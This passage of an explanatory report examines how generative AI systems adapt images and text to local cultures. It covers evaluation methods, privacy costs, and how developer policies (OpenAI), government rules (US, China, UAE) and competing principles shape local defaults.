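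Malakouti and colleagues combined the vectors of other countries to represent a country with no training pictures. Simple combinations made the pictures worse than the original model's. Giving more weight to countries with similar written descriptions raised the combined score from 3.75 to 3.82, and local raters ranked this version first in 10 of 11 countries. This method risks showing one country with its neighbours' clothes and customs, a fault local people already complain about.

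For text, developers can tell a model during training where each document comes from. Mukherjee and colleagues trained small language models from scratch on news articles, each labelled at the top with its web address, country and continent. They then tested the models on 1,700 questions that have different right answers in two countries. A model passed only if it favoured each country's right answer when the question carried that country's label.

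The largest model trained with labels, which had 3 billion parameters, passed 24.1% of the pairs. A matching model trained without labels passed 21.4%, although it saw the same labels during the test. For models with 1 billion parameters, the figures were 7.8% and 6.0%. Training with labels helped, but the best model still failed on about three-quarters of the pairs, though much larger models may do better.

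The web address alone gave most of the benefit in a related test of how well the models predicted text. This is useful because developers often discard addresses when they prepare training data. But when Mukherjee and colleagues left a whole continent's articles out of the training data, the models predicted that continent's news less well, with or without labels.

### Community datasets and regional models

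Local data has to come from somewhere, and websites record some countries far better than others. In October 2025, Google researchers published a method for filling the gaps. Stepanyan, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Cultural Resources for Improving Generative Models*, collected foods, clothes, festivals, landmarks and other items from 29 countries in three stages:

1. They extracted items from Wikidata.
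2. They had Gemini 1.5 Pro suggest items that were not yet on the list, up to 300 for each country and topic. Three local people checked the 30% with the least web search popularity.
3. They asked people in nine countries, including Brazil, Ghana, India and Japan, for foods, clothes and festivals. This added about 200 new items per topic.

The second stage accepted an item if at least one of the three people recognised it. This rule keeps regional dishes that most people in the country have never heard of, but it also lets in some mistakes. Nobody checked the other 70% of Gemini's suggestions, because the researchers assumed that popular items were more likely to be real.

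Stepanyan and colleagues then used the list to see which countries appear in answers to questions that don't mention a country, such as which dishes to recommend to a chef. Items from the United States appeared in 63% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers, compared with 20% for Brazil, 15% for Japan, 9% for Portugal and 3% for Nigeria. Countries with longer lists have more chances of a match, so small differences mean little. The GPT-4o results are less reliable because its figures for clothing and historical events are identical for all 29 countries, which looks like a copying error.

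The researchers did not retrain a model on the data. Their work shows that community contributions can include things that databases and language models miss, but it does not yet show that adding them makes a model's outputs more local.

Another approach is to build a model for one region. *Aligning AI with Culture*, published in Communications of the ACM, describes two examples. Maritaca AI, a Brazilian company, develops Sabiá-3 for Portuguese speakers and Brazilian norms. BharatGen, an Indian government initiative, released Param 1 in February 2025. Param 1 has 2.9 billion parameters and covers 19 Indian language variations. Indian languages make up 25% of its training data, compared with about 0.01% for typical large models.

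The article gives no test scores for either model, and a larger share of local data does not guarantee better answers. Param 1 is far smaller than commercial chatbots, and a large model could be trained on more Indian text in total even if that text is a small share of its data. The article also notes that many communities lack money for such projects and may disagree about who should govern them.

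A regional model does not solve the class photo problem either. A model that treats Portuguese as Brazilian by default would suit most people who write in Portuguese, but it would be more likely to give a user from Portugal or Mozambique output for the wrong country. It would be a good choice once the system had established that the user wanted output for Brazil.

### A test that separates adaptation from stereotyping

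A system can look well adapted in a test that only asks whether raters recognise the country, because flags and national dress are easy to recognise. A better test would send the same requests with every combination of signals:

| What varies | Values |
|---|---|
| Request | Ten that depend on place, such as a class photo, and ten that do not, such as a water molecule |
| Place in the prompt | None, Brazil, Portugal, Japan |
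| Language | Portuguese, Japanese, English |
| Device location | Hidden, Brazil, Portugal, Japan |

This makes 960 combinations. With 30 pictures for each, the test needs 28,800 pictures. Smaller sets would make variety hard to judge. If a type of school should appear in 10% of pictures, it will be missing by chance from about 35% of sets of 10, but only 4% of sets of 30.

Each request that depends on place also needs an intended place, which the system cannot see unless the prompt names it. If the system asks, a simulated user can answer from this hidden information. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) uses such a simulated user, who may answer only what the hidden version of the question settles and must otherwise say "I don't know". Every question the system asks should carry a small penalty, so that it does not gain by asking for a location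 when place is irrelevant, as in a request about a water molecule.

The test should produce four scores:

- Accuracy is the share of pictures in which people from the intended place find no factual error.
- Variety is how many of the country's common types of school, region and family appear in a set of 30. Local people should write the list before they see any pictures.
- Stereotyping is how much more often familiar symbols appear than local people would expect. Raters should record demeaning pictures separately, because not every stereotype is demeaning. In *Back to the Communities*, Ugandan evaluators found 60% of the pictures of their country demeaning, the highest share of any group.
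- Unwanted change is the difference between pictures of the same neutral subject when the signals differ, minus the difference between repeated runs with the same signals. The subtraction matters because an image model seldom draws the same picture twice.

The combination of scores shows what a system is doing:

| System | Accuracy | Variety | Stereotyping | Unwanted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
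| Ignores place | Low outside its default country | Low | Low | None |
| Adds national symbols | Mixed | Low | High | High |
| Always draws the most typical school | High | Low | Low | None |
| Adapts well | High | High | Low | None |

Averaging the scores would hide these differences. In the cultural vector experiment, the combined score for new activities improved even though exaggeration got slightly worse.

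Tests should also score pictures in pairs, as Mukherjee and colleagues do, and count a pair as right only if both pictures are right. In a test split evenly between Brazil and Japan, a system that always draws a Brazilian school gets half the pictures right but no pairs, because it never changes the school when the place changes. When the prompt names a place, the test should instead check that the user's location makes no difference. A request for a class photo in Brazil should produce the same range of schools whether it comes from Lisbon or Osaka.

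Local raters could judge each set of 30 pictures on one sheet. That would still leave 480 sheets of place-dependent pictures, so developers will probably want an automatic judge for some of the work. They should test the judge with pairs of pictures that differ in one relevant detail. *NormViz* (2026) makes such pairs by editing pictures, for example turning a red gift envelope yellow. If a judge gives a class photo the same score after someone swaps the Japanese uniforms for Brazilian ones, developers can't rely on its accuracy score.

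### The privacy cost of guessing

Adapting to place gives developers a reason to collect information about users. Language models can usually identify someone's country from one or two clues in a conversation, so hiding the device's location does not prevent the guess. In the class photo case, the most likely guess is that the user is a Brazilian migrant in Japan. If the system saves that guess, other people or programs may later use it for advertising, job screening or something worse, even if it is wrong.

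People who live outside their country of origin or belong to a minority benefit most from a system that does not assume they are like everyone around them. They could also be harmed most by a record of their ethnicity or migration status. If the system guesses ethnicity from a name or photograph, it may also give people stereotyped answers that they did not ask for and cannot explain.

Mukherjee and colleagues recommend treating geographic information as context, not as a stand-in for a person's identity or values. For example, a system could record "school: Japan" for one picture instead of "user: Brazilian" in a profile, and delete the record when the conversation ends. It could also show the place it has assumed so that the user can change it. The system seldom needs to know more than the country to make a picture, but it needs a more exact location to find a nearby restaurant.

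Privacy is another reason to ask users about the picture they want, because asking reveals less about them than guessing who they are. The proposed test includes requests with the location hidden, so it can also show whether location data is worth collecting. If knowing the device's location raised accuracy for class photos only from 80% to 81%, a developer would struggle to justify collecting it for that purpose.

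## Who decides what the local default is

Even when a system knows that a user wants a picture of India, it must choose whose version of India to show. It could follow what most people there do, what the government prefers or what the law allows. These may conflict, and each can leave out minorities. Which group is the majority also depends on where the boundary is drawn, since Muslims are a minority in India but the majority in Kashmir.

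In practice, developers choose the local default, along with governments that buy from them or regulate them. Better technical methods do not settle what the default should be, because a steering vector or a local dataset only moves outputs towards the target its makers chose.

### OpenAI's localisation policy

The most explicit policy from a developer is OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), published on 6 February. OpenAI argues that few countries can build a leading model themselves, so most will have to adapt someone else's. The policy sets these limits for ChatGPT:

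| Part of the output | What localisation may do |
|---|---|
| Language and tone | Change them |
| Substance and balance of facts | Nothing |
| Content that local law prohibits | Leave it out, if each response states what type of information is missing and why |
| Added information | Add it, if the response identifies it as an addition |

The notice about missing content does not include that content. Other limits, including bans on persecution, mass surveillance and "targeted or scaled exclusion", apply wherever people use OpenAI's models.

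The policy is much clearer about facts than about values. OpenAI writes that local relevance includes "reflecting cultural norms and values", which goes further than language and tone. A chatbot could advise a user in Delhi to accept her parents' choice of husband and a user in Boston to ignore it, while giving both the same facts. OpenAI does not explain in the policy whether this would be acceptable.

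It also has two large exceptions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, ranks instructions by authority, and localisation may normally override only the lowest rank, called guidelines. But this limit does not apply to "legal compliance". A government therefore cannot get a fact left out just by asking for a different balance, but it can pass a law that requires the omission. Users would at least see a notice, unless the law also banned the notice, which the policy does not address.

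The other exception is that the promises about facts and notices cover only products that OpenAI offers directly to consumers. OpenAI encourages developers who build on its models, and organisations that buy ChatGPT subscriptions, to follow the same principles but does not require it. OpenAI reasons that users can always turn to the consumer version. That is less reassuring for a pupil whose school provides the chatbot, or for people in a country that blocks the consumer version.

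### Estonia and Chile

The policy's only named example is a pilot in Estonia, where OpenAI was testing a version of ChatGPT for students that incorporates local curricula and teaching approaches. The pilot is part of a wider school programme. *Estonia First to Welcome ChatGPT to Schools* (Johnson, 2025) reports a plan to give tenth- and eleventh-grade pupils and teachers access from September 2025.

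Estonia has a national curriculum to adapt to, but more than a quarter of its people speak Russian as their first language, and a lesson on the Soviet period may differ from what some Russian-speaking pupils hear at home. Adapting to the curriculum means adapting to the state's version, which is a reasonable choice for a school but may not suit every pupil. The pilot also uses ChatGPT Edu, which OpenAI sells to institutions, so the promises about facts and notices appear to be optional there.

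Not all later agreements involve localised chatbots. In November 2026, OpenAI announced a partnership with Chile to support AI in public administration, train civil servants and help start-ups. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups* that the agreement is non-binding and specifies no investment. None of its stated aims is to change how ChatGPT depicts or addresses Chileans.

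### The version planned for the United Arab Emirates

On the day OpenAI published its policy, the news site Semafor reported that the company was working on a version of ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Its partner was G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group whose chairman is the UAE president's brother and national security adviser. The claims that Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, reported have different sources:

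| Claim | Source |
|---|---|
| The version would suit the local language, political outlook and speech restrictions | Unnamed people familiar with the matter |
| It is for use by the government | OpenAI officials |
| The UAE hopes it will express a political line consistent with the monarchy's | One unnamed person who worked on the project |
| The global ChatGPT will remain available, with notices where Emirati law prohibits content | OpenAI's plans, as reported |
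| A user who asks about gay rights might see such a notice | The reporter's own hypothetical example |

OpenAI officials confirmed who the intended user is, but the claim about the monarchy comes from one person's account of what the client hopes for. That account does not show that OpenAI agreed.

Most of the reported plan fits OpenAI's policy. Fluency in the local dialect is a change of language, and the policy allows legal restrictions with a notice. But to follow a political line that consistently favoured the monarchy, a chatbot would have to change the balance of facts on at least some questions, which the policy rules out for the consumer version. A version for government use seems to fall outside that rule, so OpenAI could build it without breaking its published policy.

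How much this matters depends on who reads the answers. Civil servants who draft letters with the system presumably know their employer's views, but residents who ask the same system questions on a government website might take its answers as neutral. OpenAI's ban on using its models for manipulation or for "eroding participation in civic processes" would still apply, but the company would have to decide whether a slanted answer breaks the ban.

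The plan also conflicts with how OpenAI first described the programme it belongs to. When OpenAI (2025) launched OpenAI for Countries, it offered customised versions of ChatGPT "to citizens" and presented the programme as a way to spread "democratic AI", which includes preventing governments from using AI to amass control. The word "citizens" also fits the UAE poorly, since nearly nine in ten residents are foreign nationals. A chatbot that speaks the Emirati dialect and follows the government's outlook would be local in one sense but would match only a small part of the population.

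Abu Dhabi has since signed a series of agreements with OpenAI, after the emirate's crown prince met the company's chief executive, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (2026). Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government* (2026) lists four, covering government services, energy, investment and education. The emirate also launched a pilot in which AI helps check food imports while officials make the final decisions. These announcements do not show whether the version Semafor described now exists or what political line it takes.

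### The US order on ideological neutrality

Governments also influence defaults through general rules. In July 2025, President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order that tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Models must be truthful, giving priority to historical accuracy and admitting uncertainty. They must also be ideologically neutral, so developers may not deliberately build in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

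The order describes diversity, equity and inclusion as a threat to accuracy, and its definition includes "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs". One of its examples is a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and founding fathers, evidently a reference to the Gemini episode. But the order itself applies only to models that generate text. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) tells agencies to use the same guidance for image generators "where practicable".

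The two principles agree for a historical picture but are harder to apply to a picture of "a person". In the tests from January 2026, GPT Image 1.5 drew White people at a rate far above their share of the US population. A developer who corrected this would deliberately change racial representation and make it more accurate. Neither the order nor the guidance specifies a target distribution or whether such a correction counts as manipulation.

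In practice, the rules depend heavily on disclosure. Vendors must give agencies their usage policy, technical summaries of the model, user guides and a way to report biased outputs. The order also lets vendors meet the neutrality principle by disclosing information such as the system prompt, so an openly stated instruction to vary the people depicted might be allowed. The law firm Crowell & Moring takes a similar view in *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, noting that the guidance bans no particular model. The penalties could still make developers cautious, because if a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end its contract and charge it the cost of removing the model.

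Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules, and in May the Department of Energy (2026) issued instructions for applying the guidance to its contracts. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. It does not cover models that private users buy, and the order states that the government should be "hesitant" to regulate those.

Under the guidance, a US agency that wants more information may ask a vendor about any changes it made to comply with another government's regulations. A company that adapts a model to Emirati law might therefore have to explain those changes to the agency, although the guidance does not forbid them.

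### China's rules for generative services

China regulates generative AI services offered to the public, regardless of who buys them. The central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on 15 August 2023 and cover services that generate text, images, audio and video for the public in mainland China. Providers must uphold the "Core Socialist Values" and may not generate content that undermines national unity or harms the nation's image. They must also take steps to prevent discrimination by race, ethnicity, faith, nationality, region, sex, age, profession or health. If a foreign service breaks the rules, regulators can have it blocked.

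*Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), a national standard in effect since November 2025, turns these duties into tests. It lists 31 types of risk, from inciting separatism to discriminating by region. Developers should test a model with at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 types, and at least 90% of the sampled outputs should be free of these risks. The Georgetown University centre that translated the standard doubts that regulators can enforce its stricter measures in such a competitive industry.

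The standard also limits refusals. Developers must have at least 500 questions that a model should answer, including at least 20 each on China's culture, customs, ethnicity and history. A chatbot that avoided every question about Tibetans would therefore risk failing, but its answers must not undermine national unity.

Under another clause, providers should bring outputs closer to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception", with the stated aim of reducing errors. This causes no difficulty for chemistry, but on family customs, mainstream perception will usually mean the view of the Han majority. Ethnic minorities made up 8.89% of the population in the 2020 census, or more than 125 million people, according to Xinhua's *China's law on ethnic affairs takes effect* (2026).

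The law that Xinhua was reporting on took effect on 1 July 2026. It requires state bodies, schools, businesses and social organisations to promote a "strong sense of community for the Chinese nation" (JURIST, *China passes 'ethnic unity' law critics say threatens minority rights*, 2026). AI companies are businesses, so the duty presumably applies to them. *Comparison chart* (Wei, 2026) reproduces the law's preamble in Chinese, which describes the country's peoples as having together created a single Chinese culture.

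Supporters and critics disagree about what the law means for minorities. Xinhua describes its aim as cohesion and common prosperity among all 56 recognised ethnic groups. Amnesty International, in *China* (2026), expects it to entrench forced assimilation and warns that it could further criminalise activities such as promoting minority languages. The same dispute applies on a small scale to which language an image generator puts on the blackboard when it draws a Tibetan classroom.

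### One family picture and five ways to decide

Suppose that an imaginary country's law recognises marriage only between one man and one woman. Of every 100 families with children:

- 70 have a married mother and father
- in 20, a single parent or grandparents are raising the children
- 7 have a man and two wives, married in a religious ceremony that the state does not recognise
- 3 have two parents of the same sex

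A user there asks for "a picture of a family". Another asks for "a family with two mothers". A year later, parliament legalises same-sex marriage, although most people still disapprove of it. The table shows what would probably happen under five approaches:

| Approach | "A family" | "A family with two mothers" | After the law changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the government's view of marriage | Any of the first 90 families | Possibly refused | Two mothers may appear |
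| Follow the majority | A married mother and father every time | Depends on public opinion | No change |
| Apply universal rights | A mix that does not permanently exclude a group | Drawn | No change |
| Leave it to the user | Whatever the developer's default is | Drawn | No change |
| Avoid any fixed local culture | A varied mix, open to revision | Drawn | The mix may need revising |

The government's approach goes further than the law. A law about who may marry does not restrict what people may draw, and a picture of two women with a child does not show whether they are married. Unless the country also bans such pictures, a system does not have to refuse to make them in order to comply with the law.

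**Local self-determination.** Supporters of letting each society decide argue that outsiders have done it badly. Developers abroad have produced systems that put chalets in most pictures of Switzerland and sombreros on Mexicans, and people in those countries had no say. Supporters also complain of double standards. Beijing Review (2026), a Chinese state magazine, argues that Western observers treat state-led integration as coercive in non-Western countries but as a domestic matter elsewhere.

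It is hard to decide who speaks for the society. The government and the majority disagree about the family picture once the law changes, and the ten families outside the law disagree with both from the start. International law does not settle the question in favour of the state. The International Campaign for Tibet's *New PRC Ethnic Unity and Progress Law Enforces Assimilation of Tibetans* cites the right to pursue cultural development freely, in a covenant that China ratified in 2001. That right appears in the covenant's article on the self-determination of peoples, so a minority can invoke it against its own government. Anyone who objects to a Californian company choosing the default for Tibetans still needs a separate argument for letting Beijing choose it.

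On the universal rights view, neither a government nor a majority may decide that a group should disappear from a system's outputs. This principle works best as a minimum standard. It would rule out a system that draws thousands of families and never includes two mothers, or one that refuses a lesbian couple's request for a picture of a family like theirs. It does not determine what any single picture should show or how often each kind of family should appear.

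Rights bodies also do not treat all ten excluded families alike. The UN Human Rights Committee decided in 2002 that the main treaty on civil and political rights does not oblige states to let same-sex couples marry. The UN committee on women's rights has held since 1994 that polygamous marriage violates a woman's right to equality. A developer who followed these bodies on marriage might depict neither kind of family. Separating depiction from endorsement would be more consistent, since a child with two stepmothers has the same interest in seeing a recognisable family whether or not the committee approves of the marriage.

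**User choice.** OpenAI argues for this approach. It writes that its models generally follow instructions, rather than the company's view of what is good for society, because it would otherwise be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This works well for the user who asks for two mothers, because the request is clear and harms nobody.

When a user asks only for "a family", the developer's default decides what kind of family appears, and people who do not know that other families are missing have no reason to ask for them. Users may also have less choice than they think. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks the instructions of the organisation that deploys a model above those of its users, so a ministry could tell a school chatbot to draw only married couples, and a pupil's request would not override that.

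Critics of essentialism, the idea that a group has a fixed nature, reject the question of what a typical family in a country looks like, because people disagree about marriage and that disagreement is part of the culture. A default also goes out of date. Models' answers to values surveys already lag behind public opinion by several years, so a model might keep depicting families as an old law defined them after parliament has replaced it.

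The objection is strongest against a single stored picture of each country. A system still needs a local default, because it has to draw somebody, and without local information it often draws something close to an American family. Drawing families in proportion to the population would be less rigid but would not satisfy everyone. With four pictures per request, only about 11% of users would see a same-sex couple and about 25% would see a man with two wives. Setting the proportions would also require counting households that the state may not recognise and that may not want to be counted.

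The five approaches conflict less if different people make different decisions. Under three of them, a model would draw two mothers when a user asks for them, so a developer could guarantee such pictures in every country where they are legal. Local people, including people from the ten families outside the marriage law, could decide the mix of families shown when a user asks only for "a family". A government could still ban some pictures, but it would have to do so openly.

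OpenAI's policy requires a notice when ChatGPT leaves something out because of a law, but not when the omission comes from the default. If a country banned pictures of same-sex parents, ChatGPT would have to tell the user that it had left something out and why, but it would not have to if its default never included same-sex parents.
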